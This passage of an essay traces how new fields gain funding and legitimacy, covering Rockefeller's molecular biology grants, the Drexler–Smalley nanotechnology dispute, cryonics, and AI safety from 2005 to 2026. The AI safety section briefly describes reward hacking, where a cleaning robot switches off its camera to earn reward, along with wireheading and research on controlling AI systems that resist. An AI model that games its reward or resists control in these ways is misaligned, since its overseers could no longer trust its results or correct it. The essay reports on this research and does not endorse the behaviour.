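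Kohler (1976), in *The management of science*, used the foundation's archives to reconstruct how the programme began. In the 1920s the Rockefeller boards mostly gave universities money for buildings and endowments, and their leaders looked down on grants to individual researchers as academic charity. Most biologists worked within separate disciplines, such as genetics and embryology, and reformers in several of these already hoped physics and chemistry would transform their fields.

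Weaver paid for specific projects that usually applied a physical technique to a biological problem. A typical grant was about $6,700 a year for three years. Harold Urey and a group of biologists and biochemists at Columbia University received one to use heavy water in biological research. Niels Bohr and two colleagues received another to use radioactive isotopes in physiology, and The Svedberg received support for the ultracentrifuge, which spins samples fast enough to separate large molecules. By the end of 1934 Weaver had chosen 39 projects, 16 of them in biochemistry and biophysics and only six in genetics.

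This gave Weaver far more influence over the direction of research than his predecessors had. He chose projects by how well they fitted his programme, sought out applicants, and often discreetly shaped their plans. Raymond Fosdick, a trustee who later became the foundation's president, admitted the danger in a 1934 report, writing that if a foundation announced an interest in astronomy, plenty of institutions would develop a zeal for it.

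Several scientists whom the foundation consulted that year disliked the programme. Simon Flexner, head of the Rockefeller Institute for Medical Research, thought it would tempt scientists to choose topics for the grants. He found it odd that mathematicians and physicists should dominate research in biology, and he did not consider the idea new. David Edsall, dean of Harvard Medical School, supported the general aim but doubted the optimistic claims Weaver and his president were making. He expected progress to be slow but thought it would probably become very important within a few decades. He was about right, since James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA in 1953.

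### How much credit the foundation deserves

The foundation's admirers give it a lot of credit. Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of American donors, says Rockefeller money rooted the new science "almost singlehandedly". The Rockefeller Foundation itself credits Weaver's relationships with researchers and his well-aimed grants with launching the field. FreakTakes, whose author wants today's donors to imitate Weaver, notes that 15 of the 18 scientists who had won Nobel Prizes for molecular biology by 1965 had received Rockefeller money, on average about two decades before their prizes.

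That record shows that Weaver and his colleagues could recognise talent early, but it is weak evidence of what the grants changed. Suppose the foundation was supporting four fifths of the most promising people in the area. Then 14 or 15 of the 18 winners would have had its money even if the grants had made no difference. A better test would be to follow the careers of the scientists Weaver turned down.

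Kohler's account also suggests that the programme was less one man's bold, long-term commitment to a single field than it appears in hindsight. Weaver's first proposal, in the autumn of 1932, covered all the natural sciences, including the earth and atmosphere. Max Mason, then the foundation's president, cut most of it, and the trustees removed the earth sciences in 1934. Weaver had also hoped to make larger grants to institutions, but the Depression forced him to rely on medium-sized project grants. In its first years the programme also included hormones, vitamins and the biology of sex, and it was justified as part of a plan for "psychobiology" that promised to help explain human behaviour. Another division took over those subjects only in 1937, and Weaver coined the name "molecular biology" the following year.

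Weaver's basic idea was not original either, according to Kohler, who thought biologists knew better than Weaver how hard it would be to carry out. But Kohler considered it an advantage that Weaver was an outsider. A biologist might have tried to strengthen his own discipline, whereas Weaver looked for problems that people from several disciplines could attack together. Olby (1990), in *The Molecular Revolution in Biology*, names Weaver as the first person to use the term "molecular biology" for a broad research programme, but notes that the new approach depended on powerful techniques biophysicists had already developed.

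The historian Pnina Abir-Am challenged the foundation's reputation more directly in the 1980s. Abir-Am argued that Weaver's programme mainly moved techniques from physics into biology, and that it was a mistake to regard it as the source of the new discipline. Several other scholars, including Olby, joined the dispute, which is partly about what counts as molecular biology. Someone who thinks the field grew out of isotopes, ultracentrifuges and X-ray pictures of molecules will give Weaver more credit than someone who thinks it grew out of new ideas about genes.

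The phage group's history suggests that the foundation deserves only part of the credit for molecular biology. Delbrück and other physicists had turned to biology for their own reasons, and FreakTakes acknowledges that Weaver relied on Delbrück and Salvador Luria to bring in young scientists. The foundation probably helped most by making expensive instruments and collaboration across disciplines possible during the 1930s, when money was short. It contributed less to the field's central ideas.

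The programme ended in 1951. By then, according to Philanthropy Roundtable, industry and public funders were vigorously pursuing the same techniques, and the foundation moved its money to agriculture. The field could continue without its first patron, so it had at least become established, regardless of who deserves the credit for its discoveries.

### Do the obvious tools work?

Muehlhauser's main conclusion was that funders have already tried most of the obvious ways to build a young field, and that these often work. In academic fields, these methods include workshops, conferences, fellowships, courses, professorships and research centres. He found that fields differed widely in who funded them, how actively the funders shaped the work, and how much of the growth came from deliberate effort rather than outside events.

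Muehlhauser considers geriatrics a typical case. By the early 1980s the field already had journals, textbooks and professional societies in the United States, but too few specialists for an ageing population. The John A. Hartford Foundation then paid for research centres, doctoral students, training and new curricula, and its grantees persuaded licensing agencies to put questions on geriatrics in medical exams. By 2012 the foundation had made 560 grants worth $451 million. Some had disappointing results, but Muehlhauser has little doubt that the field would have grown much more slowly without this funding.

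Hartford spent more than twenty times as much as the early funders of bioethics, before adjusting for inflation. This is only weak evidence that influence costs less early on, because the two tasks were very different. Hartford was helping to train doctors, nurses and social workers for a whole country. The bioethics funders needed only a few dozen scholars, and they were lucky that doctors had left the subject alone.

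Outside events can also cause most of the change that a funder seems to have produced. American environmentalism grew rapidly in the 1960s and 1970s, mainly through small donors and local groups. One of its most useful legal tools was a 1969 law that requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects. The large environmental organisations had almost no part in passing it and did not at first see its importance. A foundation that was supporting them in 1969 could easily have taken credit for the law.

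A funder's success may also depend on who benefits from the ideas. Muehlhauser suspects that neoliberalism, the revival of free-market economics after the 1930s, succeeded mainly through the support of businesses and wealthy people who stood to gain from its policies. He doubts the same strategy would work as well for ideas without such supporters. Manne's quick success with the eleven corporations is a small example of that advantage.

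### The fields that nobody wrote up

Muehlhauser looked for cases partly in collections of philanthropy's successes, including Philanthropy Roundtable's *Almanac of American Philanthropy*, and favoured fields with helpful written histories. He included two slow-growing fields, cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, but was unlikely to include a field that disappeared after funders paid for a few workshops and fellowships.

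Suppose, for example, that foundations try to build up 100 young fields and 20 flourish, while 20 of 100 similar fields flourish without any foundation's help. The grants would have made no difference. But an almanac of philanthropic successes would describe only the 20 funded fields that flourished, and a reader would find workshops and fellowships in the early history of every one. To estimate the grants' effect, the reader would also need to know about the other 180 fields.

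Muehlhauser says he read several histories of bioethics but investigated the other fields more quickly, spending less than ten hours on the conservative legal movement. So his report is better evidence that the obvious tools can work than of how often they do.

Historians could look for cases in which chance decided where the money went. One candidate is the brief tenure of Weaver's predecessor, Herman Spoehr, a plant physiologist who took charge of the Rockefeller division in 1930. He proposed to support the basic science behind agriculture and forestry, including photosynthesis, but he resigned in August 1931 and his plan went no further. Kohler observes that the division's programme then depended heavily on individual preference. If Spoehr had stayed, the foundation might have become known for plant science. Historians could compare how molecular biology developed after it gained a rich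 patron with how plant science developed after it narrowly missed having one.

### Ten attempts to develop a technology

Ben Snodin and Megan Kinniment tried to compare fields more systematically by studying ten academic fields that each set out to develop a technology, including fusion power, quantum computing, RNA vaccines and AI. They called a field *self-sustaining* once it could attract the money and people it needed without relying on a particular small group. They judged that quantum computing was not self-sustaining in 1993, when a few theorists worked on it with general funding for basic science, but that it was by 1996. By then, Peter Shor had published a method for quickly factoring large numbers on a quantum computer, and parts of the American government had begun asking for research proposals.

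The researchers checked each field in each year for 29 factors, such as an early prototype, a network of researchers in regular contact, and a prestigious advocate. They found that a field with fewer than 13 factors was unlikely to become self-sustaining the following year, while one with more than 20 had a much better chance. This is weak evidence against the idea that a single well-chosen intervention can establish a field.

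Eight of the ten fields had become self-sustaining, after a median of 18 years. The quickest, genetic circuits, took five years from the first deliberate work, while meat grown from cells took 63. The other two fields were still not self-sustaining after 31 and 40 years, and including them as unfinished raises the median to 22.5 years. A funder who plans to judge a new field after one or two five-year grants will often have to decide before the outcome is clear.

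Money alone was not enough. All eight successful fields received at least $1 million a year, in 1990 dollars, from funders who accepted a high risk of failure. Some then took more than ten years to become self-sustaining. The two unsuccessful fields also received such funding for a decade or more.

Most fields had no prestigious advocate when they became self-sustaining. This fits poorly with Frickel and Gross's emphasis on high-status scholars, though their theory was mainly about how movements start. Working prototypes may also let a technology's supporters persuade people without a famous advocate, but bioethicists had nothing comparable to show.

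The study has its own weaknesses. Snodin and Kinniment usually spent 10 to 20 hours on a field, and the same person judged both the factors and the year in which the field became self-sustaining. That person might have been tempted to choose a year when several factors appeared together. A few factors, such as having researchers available, are almost part of the definition of success. Snodin and Kinniment describe their short explanations of each field's rise, *Micro Summaries on How Each Field Became Self-Sustaining*, as speculative. The study also doesn't measure whether a field took a good direction, only whether it could survive.

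The two fields that had not become self-sustaining were atomically precise manufacturing, another name for molecular nanotechnology, and a programme for repairing the damage of ageing. Both lacked early prototypes and faced opposition from mainstream scientists, whereas all eight successful fields had prototypes and no such opposition when they became self-sustaining. Snodin warns that he and Kinniment knew about these two through futurist circles, which may favour ambitious ideas that other scientists reject. It is also unclear whether scientists objected because there were no prototypes, or whether their objections kept away people who could have built them.

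## How molecular nanotechnology and cryonics were shut out

Established scientists who oppose a new field may not only criticise its claims but also tell funders, journalists and the public that its members are not doing science at all. This happened to the founders of both molecular nanotechnology and cryonics. Cryonics stayed small, while nanotechnology became a large government programme run by scientists who had little regard for Eric Drexler, the man who had made the word famous.

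### Gieryn's account of boundary work

Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, studied how scientists distinguish science from non-science in practice. Philosophers have long looked instead for a feature that all science has and nothing else does. Karl Popper, for instance, proposed that a scientific theory must be one that observations could refute. Gieryn used the term "boundary work" for crediting science with selected qualities in order to mark some other activity as non-science. He found scientists doing this to extend their authority into areas claimed by others, to keep rivals from sharing that authority, and to protect their research from outside control.

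The qualities scientists attribute to science depend on whom they are arguing against. The Victorian physicist John Tyndall wanted public money and more science teaching, and he saw both the clergy and the engineers as obstacles. He described science as practical and faithful to observable facts when he compared it with religion, but as theoretical and worth pursuing for its own sake when he compared it with engineering. Gieryn did not think Tyndall was being dishonest, because science has both sets of qualities.

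Gieryn's example of keeping rivals out is the dispute over phrenology in early nineteenth-century Edinburgh. Phrenologists believed that each mental faculty had its own organ in the brain, and that they could judge character by feeling the skull for bumps. George Combe, their leading advocate in the city, told audiences to check this with their own eyes. Edinburgh's anatomists answered that only trained people could judge such claims, and that Combe's religious and political aims had spoiled his objectivity. Critics also called the theory too vague to test. When the philosopher William Hamilton reported experiments that contradicted one of Combe's claims about the brain, Combe replied that phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one.

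The anatomists won. Combe failed to get the university's chair of logic and could not form a phrenology section in the British Association for the Advancement of Science. Physiological psychologists later adopted some of phrenology's ideas without accepting Combe as a colleague. The anatomists were defending their own position, but Hamilton's complaint was also good. Boundary work is therefore poor evidence about whether the excluded group was right.

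### Drexler's assemblers

In a 1981 paper, K. Eric Drexler proposed building complex structures by mechanically guiding molecules into place. His 1986 book *Engines of Creation* brought the idea to a general audience. It described *assemblers*, tiny machines that would position reactive molecules so precisely that they could build almost anything the laws of nature allow, including copies of themselves. Drexler expected assemblers to make manufacturing clean, extend life enormously and open up the solar system. He also warned that self-copying machines could threaten life on Earth. He called all this "nanotechnology" and co-founded the Foresight Institute to prepare society for it.

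Drexler also did technical work. He earned a doctorate in molecular nanotechnology at MIT in 1991 and published the physics and engineering a year later in a long book, *Nanosystems*. But this work was theory about machines that nobody could yet build, and it reached far fewer people than *Engines of Creation*.

Granqvist and Laurila (2011), in *Rage against Self-replicating Machines*, traced the development of nanotechnology between 1986 and 2005 using 16 interviews, 52 issues of the Foresight Institute's newsletter, the records of 12 congressional hearings and several hundred news stories. At first, futurists defined nanotechnology as self-copying machines. This definition then spread through popular culture, and scientists began to see its political uses. In the last phase, scientists presented various kinds of existing research as nanotechnology and pushed the futurists to the margins.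 Granqvist and Laurila concluded that the popular movement's stories had opened the way for the scientific field by making the government and the public receptive to nanotechnology.

### Federal money and a broader definition

The scientists defined nanotechnology as work on structures from 1 to 100 nanometres across, a nanometre being a billionth of a metre. A lot of research in chemistry, materials science and electronics fits that definition without involving assemblers.

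In November 1996, staff at several American agencies began meeting to coordinate nanotechnology research, according to the National Research Council's *Small Wonders, Endless Frontiers* (2002). The White House announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative on 21 January 2000, in *President Clinton's Budget Makes Investments in National Nanotechnology Initiative*. The administration requested $497 million for the 2001 fiscal year, up from $270 million, and planned to spend about 70 per cent of the new money on university research. The agencies received $423 million, according to Nextgov's *Congress gives nod to nanotechnology* (2000).

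Some later accounts, including Muehlhauser's, date the initiative to 2003 and credit President George W. Bush. The confusion is understandable, since the National Nanotechnology Initiative's website states both that President Clinton proposed it in 2000 and that it was "officially created in 2003". Congress passed the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) that year, and Bush signed it on 3 December. According to the US Department of Agriculture's page on the act, it gave a legal basis to activities the initiative already supported. The act also authorised about $3.7 billion for five agencies over fiscal years 2005 to 2008.

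Drexler's best-known public dispute took place in December 2003. By then, the agencies had been spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year under the broad definition for three years, so losing that dispute cannot be why he had no place in the original programme.

### The exchange with Smalley

Drexler's opponent was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, which are cage-shaped carbon molecules. Smalley had spent a decade campaigning for a national nanotechnology programme. In a 2001 article in *Scientific American*, he argued that assemblers were physically impossible. He thought an assembler would need several "fingers" to hold the atoms in a chemical reaction and control it. Since the fingers would also be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit into the space, and the atoms they held would stick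 to them.

*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced four letters between the two men. Drexler protested that he had never proposed an assembler with fingers that handle individual atoms. He said an assembler would position whole molecules, as enzymes and ribosomes do in living cells, and the atoms would stay attached to their neighbours. Smalley replied that enzymes and ribosomes work only in water, so a machine that relied on them could never make steel or a silicon crystal.

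Drexler answered that his machines would contain no enzymes. They would work like a miniature factory, with computers, conveyors and mechanical arms bringing molecules together. By controlling exactly where molecules met, the arms could prevent most unwanted reactions. Smalley objected that two molecules simply pushed together will usually react in the wrong way. He argued that the right reaction needs a large group of surrounding atoms to guide it, and that such a group would in effect be an enzyme, which would again require a liquid. He suspected that very few reactions would work reliably with Drexler's method.

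By the end, the scientific disagreement had narrowed to how many useful reactions a machine can control through position alone. Answering that question requires experiments, and neither man cited any that could settle it.

Smalley then wrote in his final letter that he had read 30 essays by Houston schoolchildren. Nearly half of the children assumed that self-copying "nanobots" were possible, and most were deeply worried about them. "You and people around you have scared our children," he told Drexler. According to Baum, Smalley believed that speculation about the dangers threatened public support for nanotechnology. He was therefore defending a research programme as well as arguing about chemistry. *Bounding an emerging technology* (Kaplan and Radin, 2011) analyses the debate as part of a political process that determined whose research counted as nanotechnology.

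### The study that Congress ordered

Drexler had asked for an independent scientific review of *molecular manufacturing*, as he now called his goal. The House of Representatives included one in its version of the 2003 bill. The final act instead ordered a study of "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules arrange themselves without a machine to place them, as water molecules do when ice forms. A 2004 article in The New Atlantis that strongly favoured Drexler complained that this made the study useless because self-assembly was already known to work.

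The same article reported that the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade association, had asked Senator John McCain's staff to remove the original study. One of the association's officials had admitted this to a reporter. Its president, Mark Modzelewski, said that legitimate scientists had no interest in Drexler's "futuristic sci-fi notions", according to a news report relayed by the Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT*. The people trying to exclude Drexler's ideas here represented companies, which had their own reasons to keep nanotechnology from sounding strange or dangerous.

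The act still reflected Drexler's fears. Congress ordered another study on developing nanotechnology responsibly. The study had to consider self-replicating machines and their release into the environment, even though the government's own research programme was not trying to build such machines. Granqvist and Laurila observed that scientists who benefit from a popular idea also become more exposed to outside interference.

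The self-assembly study was more useful than The New Atlantis had expected. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) went beyond self-assembly to examine whether factories could build complex products molecule by molecule. It found that Drexler's arguments used accepted science, but that nobody had demonstrated many of the key ideas in a laboratory. It concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast or accurate such factories might become, or which reactions they could carry out. It endorsed neither Smalley's view that assemblers were impossible nor Drexler's confidence, and recommended funding experiments that linked the theory to something researchers could test.

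### Cryonics and the cryobiologists

Cryonics is the practice of storing people at very low temperatures when medicine can no longer keep them alive, in the hope that doctors in the distant future can revive them. It began in the 1960s, and by Muehlhauser's count about 250 people had been preserved half a century later. The scientists closest to the subject are cryobiologists, who study how cold affects living cells and tissues.

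Early cryonicists wrote mostly for the general public and got a lot of media attention before they had done much technical work. Muehlhauser thinks this irritated cryobiologists, who saw a subject with no convincing evidence getting more attention than their own. Some cryobiologists also suspected, wrongly, that the publicity had brought in a lot of money. The cryonicists made things worse by speaking dismissively of the scientists whose help they most needed.

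Nearly all the details of the cryobiologists' response come from one side. Muehlhauser took them mainly from "Cold War," an essay by the cryonicist Mike Darwin, and warned that Darwin might be biased. In Darwin's account, cryobiologists repeatedly called cryonicists frauds until the cryonicists threatened to sue. Professional societies denied promotion to members with links to cryonics or asked them to resign, and changed their bylaws to stop other cryonicists from joining. Cryobiologists threatened to boycott the only company that sold suitable storage vessels, so the cryonicists had to build their own. They also wrote to California's board of funeral directors and embalmers, urging it to investigate the cryonicists and shut them down.

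Some of this should be easy to check, because bylaws and letters to public boards leave records. A society's reasons for passing somebody over are harder to establish. A cryobiologist might also describe the letter to the board as an attempt to protect dying people and their families from paying for something that did not work.

If Darwin's account is accurate, the cryobiologists went further than Drexler's critics. Smalley's letters might have discouraged chemists from working with Drexler, but they did not deprive anyone of equipment. Losing a supplier and the chance to join a professional society would have made cryonics research harder even for someone who ignored the insults.

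### Publicity or doubtful claims?

Muehlhauser suggests that both fields grew slowly partly because their advocates sought publicity before doing much technical work and disparaged established scientists. Those scientists then shut both fields out, depriving them of the people and funding they could most naturally have drawn on. He is very unsure about this and accepts that doubts about the fields' central claims might be the whole explanation.

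Those doubts probably explain much of the two fields' exclusion. Twenty years after *Engines of Creation*, the National Research Council's committee still found that the most important experiments had not been done. A young chemist would have had good reason to choose another subject even if Drexler had been polite and unknown to the public. Nobody has revived a person from cryonic storage either, and a cryobiologist could not expect to see anyone try during her career.

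Publicity also did nanotechnology some good. Smalley told Drexler that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had first drawn him into the subject. The book helped recruit one of the field's most effective campaigners, although not for Drexler's version of it. The content of the publicity seems to have done Drexler the most harm. Scientists who wanted public money had a reason to distance themselves from someone who warned of runaway machines, whether or not he had insulted them.

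The two explanations are hard to separate because they predict much the same history. People who cannot yet test their ideas in a laboratory have little to offer except books and lectures, so doubtful claims may produce both early publicity and scientific scepticism. Comparing nanotechnology with cryonics does not help, since both made well-publicised promises and lacked evidence. Historians would need to find fields whose claims were just as speculative but whose advocates avoided publicity. If those fields grew equally slowly, publicity probably made little difference.

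Another approach is to look at how scientists treat similar work that nobody connects with the disputed field. *A Matter of Size* describes a team that used the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope to carry out every step of a simple chemical reaction, and another that inserted single phosphorus atoms at chosen places in a silicon crystal. Both had taken a small step towards the kind of control Drexler wanted, and both published in a leading physics journal, so physicists clearly did not object to moving atoms around. Researchers could test whether the association with Drexler was damaging by asking reviewers to grade proposals that were identical except that only some mentioned molecular manufacturing. In cryobiology, they could follow scientists' careers before and after colleagues learned of their interest in cryonics.

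It would also help to know whether the hostility faded when the evidence improved. If cryobiologists kept cryonicists out of their societies even after the cryonicists had gotten good results preserving tissue, doubt about the science would no longer be enough to explain the exclusion.

On present evidence, the fields' doubtful claims are the more likely reason neither attracted many scientists. Publicity and disparagement may better explain why the scientists who stayed away were so hostile. That hostility could still have mattered, because each field needed only a few good experimenters to find out whether its claims deserved more attention.

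### Growth without the founder

Drexler lost control of nanotechnology while the field was growing fast. By 2003 so many people were using the word for other things that he had begun to say "molecular manufacturing" instead. Regis (2004), in *The incredible shrinking man*, called him both the godfather of nanotechnology and an industry outcast. The field continued after the quarrel, and for the 2018 fiscal year the government requested $1.2 billion for nanotechnology research, more than twice its 2001 request, without adjusting for inflation.

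Some of this growth came from relabeling existing research. Before the initiative began, the agencies were already spending $270 million a year on research that they counted as nanotechnology. In *What has nanotechnology taught us about contemporary technoscience?*, Jones (2011) argued that nanotechnology should not be considered a new scientific field. Counting grants with "nanotechnology" in the title would have made Drexler look very successful, but Snodin and Kinniment found that molecular nanotechnology still could not sustain itself.

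Like Drexler, the founders of the new economic sociology had united scattered research under a name, but they already held good academic positions. Drexler had a popular idea and a small institute, while the federal agencies could offer grants and new research centres. Any chemist working at the right scale could call their work nanotechnology without adopting Drexler's goal.

Whether this was a bad outcome depends on what one wanted from the field. Taxpayers may have got better value from chemistry and materials science than they would have from a search for assemblers. Drexler wrote in 2003 that current research on proteins, chemical synthesis and scanning probes counted as progress towards molecular manufacturing. But he did not think uncoordinated projects could achieve it, any more than they could complete another large engineering project.

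Drexler might have kept more influence if he had offered the agencies something smaller to fund. In 2006 the National Research Council's committee suggested that researchers identify a few basic experiments critical to the long-term goal, along with studies that would prove a key principle and be immediately useful. If Drexler's supporters had produced such a list by 1998, when officials were planning the federal programme, an agency could have funded an item or two without believing that assemblers were feasible.

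## How AI safety acquired its agenda, 2005 to 2026

AI safety started much like molecular nanotechnology, with a few small institutes and worries about machines that nobody could yet build. In 2016, some of its researchers published a short list of problems that people could start testing on existing systems, which Drexler's supporters had not done. By 2026, several governments had institutes for AI safety, the leading AI companies had safety teams, and researchers were publishing thousands of papers a year.

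### What counts as AI safety

AI safety is research on preventing harm from AI systems, but researchers disagree about which harms and methods belong to it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) distinguish three definitions in *What Is AI Safety?* The Safety Conception includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, whether from a biased hiring program or a machine that escapes human control. The Catastrophic Conception limits the field to preventing catastrophes that future systems might cause. The Engineering Conception limits it to work that uses the methods of safety engineering, such as identifying hazards and estimating how likely they are.

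Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend the broad definition of AI safety. They point out that most technical work studies existing models and bears on both large and small harms. For example, a language model can write hate speech and explain how to make a bomb because its training text contained both. They also argue that definitions affect who gets funding and whom officials consult. Under the Catastrophic Conception, two teams could run nearly the same experiment, but only the team that mentioned future systems would be doing AI safety.

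One objection is that a broader field might neglect catastrophes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on catastrophes would still get priority if it reduced harm more than other work did, though they suspect it does not. They assume that a broadly defined field would rank projects on their merits. Nanotechnology gives some reason to doubt this, since defining that field broadly did little for Drexler's original goal.

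### A record of 323 events

A 2026 genealogy of the field lists 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, such as the founding of an institute, a grant or an influential paper. It connects them to 129 people and organisations and 18 research directions. Foundations and strategy, which includes philosophy about humanity's future and the mathematics of idealised agents, fell from 67 per cent of events in 2005–2013 to 6 per cent in 2024–2026. Technical safety research had risen to about 60 per cent by then.

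The main weakness of these figures is that they depend on how thoroughly the compiler searched each period. The compiler covered recent years in much more detail, using announcements and papers as they appeared, and relied more on retrospective accounts for the early years. Foundational work accounts for six of the nine events in the first period (67 per cent) and about five of at least 82 in the last (6 per cent). The amount of foundational work on record therefore hardly changed, while the number of other recorded events grew many times over. The order in which directions appeared is probably more reliable than the percentages.

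### Philosophers and mathematicians

The philosopher Nick Bostrom opened the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 to study threats to humanity's long-term future. The institute that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) turned to the risks of AI at about the same time. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, was a writer with no university post. Bostrom and Yudkowsky chose their own problems. They needed little money to work on them, and the genealogy contains almost no grants before 2014.

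In 2013 MIRI moved from public outreach to mathematics. Its researchers worked on how an agent should choose between actions (decision theory) and how it should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not proved. Since there was no superintelligent machine to examine, they studied idealised agents, hoping to understand such machines before anyone built one.

This approach left out neural networks, which had won the ImageNet competition only a year earlier, and most of the people who knew how to build them. Karnofsky observed in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in 2016 that few people at organisations concerned with AI risk had much experience in mainstream AI research. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that many academics regarded AI safety as a fringe concern until quite recently, and that one compared her suspicion to what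 people feel towards someone recruiting for a religion.

### The Puerto Rico conference

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, then run entirely by volunteers, held a conference in Puerto Rico for AI researchers, lawyers, economists and people already working on AI risk. The software entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn paid for it, according to CSER (2015), a Cambridge research centre he had co-founded. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, the physicist Max Tegmark and Daniel Dewey, a researcher at Oxford, drafted a list of research priorities. The Future of Humanity Institute reported that more than 5,000 people signed the accompanying open letter.

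Elon Musk attended, and the Future of Life Institute's *January 2015 Newsletter* (2015) announced that he had given $10 million for a research programme. Nearly 300 applicants responded to the first call for proposals. The institute's *Summer 2015 Newsletter* (2015) reported awards of $7 million to 37 teams.

According to Open Philanthropy's grant page, Musk's money for the round was capped at $6 million, and Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 because its staff thought good proposals would otherwise miss out. This amount matches the genealogy's figure of $1.19 million for Open Philanthropy's spending in 2015. The genealogy also calls Open Philanthropy the field's first big donor, but Musk contributed five times as much to this round.

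A review panel chose the projects. Open Philanthropy's staff had also read the first-round applications, with help from Dario Amodei, an AI researcher advising them. They thought it was too early to know which research would be useful, and they wanted people from varied backgrounds to try different approaches. The winners included projects on learning human preferences from behaviour, the economic effects of AI, human control of weapons, and MIRI's work on superintelligent systems.

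The round included little work on deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, which soon became the main way of building AI. This may have been an unintended result of the application process. The organisers had told finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and some applicants thought the awards too small to justify the long application. Several strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected that these withdrawals explained the gap, but its staff did not get to ask the applicants why they had left.

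### Five problems and a cleaning robot

In 2016 Open Philanthropy made AI risk a major priority. Karnofsky, who ran the organisation, thought there was at least a 10 per cent chance that within 20 years AI would change the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution had. Open Philanthropy planned to focus on accidents and deliberate misuse. It gave less priority to job losses and inequality, because Karnofsky expected these to develop gradually, do less extreme damage and attract more attention from others. He also wanted leading machine learning researchers to take charge of the technical problems.

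That June, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, set out an agenda that such researchers could use. Three of the six authors worked at Google, and the others worked at OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They explained five problems with the example of a robot that cleans an office:

- *Negative side effects:* the robot knocks over a vase because going around it would take longer.
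- *Reward hacking:* the robot earns its reward when it sees no mess, so it switches off its camera.
- *Scalable oversight:* the robot has to decide what to throw away, but people have time to check only a few of its decisions.
- *Safe exploration:* the robot tries out different ways of mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- *Distributional shift:* the robot uses habits it learned in an office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous.

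Each problem came with suggested experiments. To limit side effects, for example, a designer might penalise the robot for changing its surroundings. But a robot that tries to keep everything as it was will also stop other people from changing things. The designer could instead compare the results of the robot's actions with what would have happened if it had stood still, though standing still can cause harm if the robot is carrying a heavy box. Machine learning researchers could start work on a puzzle like this without having an opinion about superintelligence.

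Amodei and colleagues left out privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, although they said they strongly supported work on them. They also avoided extreme scenarios, which they thought led to needlessly speculative discussion. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, a post on Google's research blog, Olah (2016) wrote that earlier discussion had mostly been "very hypothetical and speculative". This is an example of what Frickel and Gross called framing, since the worries had changed less than their presentation. Reward hacking, for instance, was a broader version of the older idea of *wireheading*, in which an agent seizes control of its own reward signal.

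Open Philanthropy, the field's main funder, was close to the people who wrote the list. In a short post that shares the paper's title, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Karnofsky (2016) said that four of them were friends and technical advisers of the organization, and recommended the paper as a guide to the research Open Philanthropy would be most excited to fund. A small circle was now choosing both the problems and the grants, though this does not show that the funder dictated the problems, since the researchers had also been advising the funder.

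Others soon moved in the same direction. In 2016, MIRI started a second research agenda, on advanced machine learning systems. According to the genealogy, Open Philanthropy's spending on technical safety rose from $6.6 million in 2016 to $43.2 million in 2017, but $30 million of the 2017 total was a single grant to OpenAI. The Puerto Rico programme had supported 37 projects with less than a quarter of the amount of that grant.

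### The move to large neural networks

The next change came around 2020, when language models began to improve quickly as companies made them larger. Many safety researchers concluded that advanced AI would probably be a large neural network, and that they could learn about it by experimenting on existing ones. Olah's group, then at OpenAI, began publishing detailed studies of how image-recognition networks work internally. In 2021 Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. The non-profit Redwood Research opened the same year and later developed ways to keep AI systems under control even if they try to resist.

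The people who chose the problems increasingly worked for the companies that built the models. Transformer notes that less than a decade ago a university laboratory could have trained a leading language model, but by 2025 this took more than 100,000 specialised chips. Many academics came to feel that they needed a job in industry to work on the best models.

This arrangement discouraged research that could embarrass an employer. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications, and that this influenced which projects people were willing to start. Companies could also drop a priority suddenly. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power over four years to a team working on how to control superintelligent systems, then disbanded the team ten months later.

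MIRI's mathematical research lost support because donors became less interested in theories that did not apply to neural networks. In 2024 MIRI turned from technical research to communications and policy. The Future of Humanity Institute closed the same year.

Meanwhile, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) spread far beyond AI safety. In RLHF, people compare pairs of a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers then train the first model to score well on those predictions. Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Amodei and others had published an influential version in 2017, before anyone could use it to sell a chatbot. The genealogy includes counts of papers whose titles or abstracts contain certain phrases:

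| Year | RLHF and related methods | Mechanistic interpretability and related methods | All AI safety papers, each counted once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 25 | 69 | 351 |
| 2022 | 43 | 81 | 427 |
| 2023 | 275 | 125 | 890 |
| 2024 | 1,010 | 257 | 2,191 |
| 2025 | 1,777 | 657 | 3,813 |

RLHF papers increased 71-fold in four years, and all AI safety papers about 11-fold. The sharpest rise in RLHF papers came in 2023, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT. These are keyword counts, which are crude because authors sometimes start using a phrase years after the work it describes has begun. Many of the people writing about RLHF by 2025 were also trying to make better commercial products. Their papers show that a tool from AI safety had become a standard part of machine learning, but not that more people had taken up the field's original worries.

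### Governments and companies write the priorities

ChatGPT also brought governments into the field. Britain held an international summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and set up an AI Safety Institute with £100 million in funding. The United States followed, then Canada, Australia and others. Officials wanted to know what new models could do before the public got them, so the institutes put much of their effort into *evaluations*, which are tests for dangerous abilities and behaviour. The genealogy records no grants specifically for evaluations before 2024 and almost $97 million since, most of it from governments.

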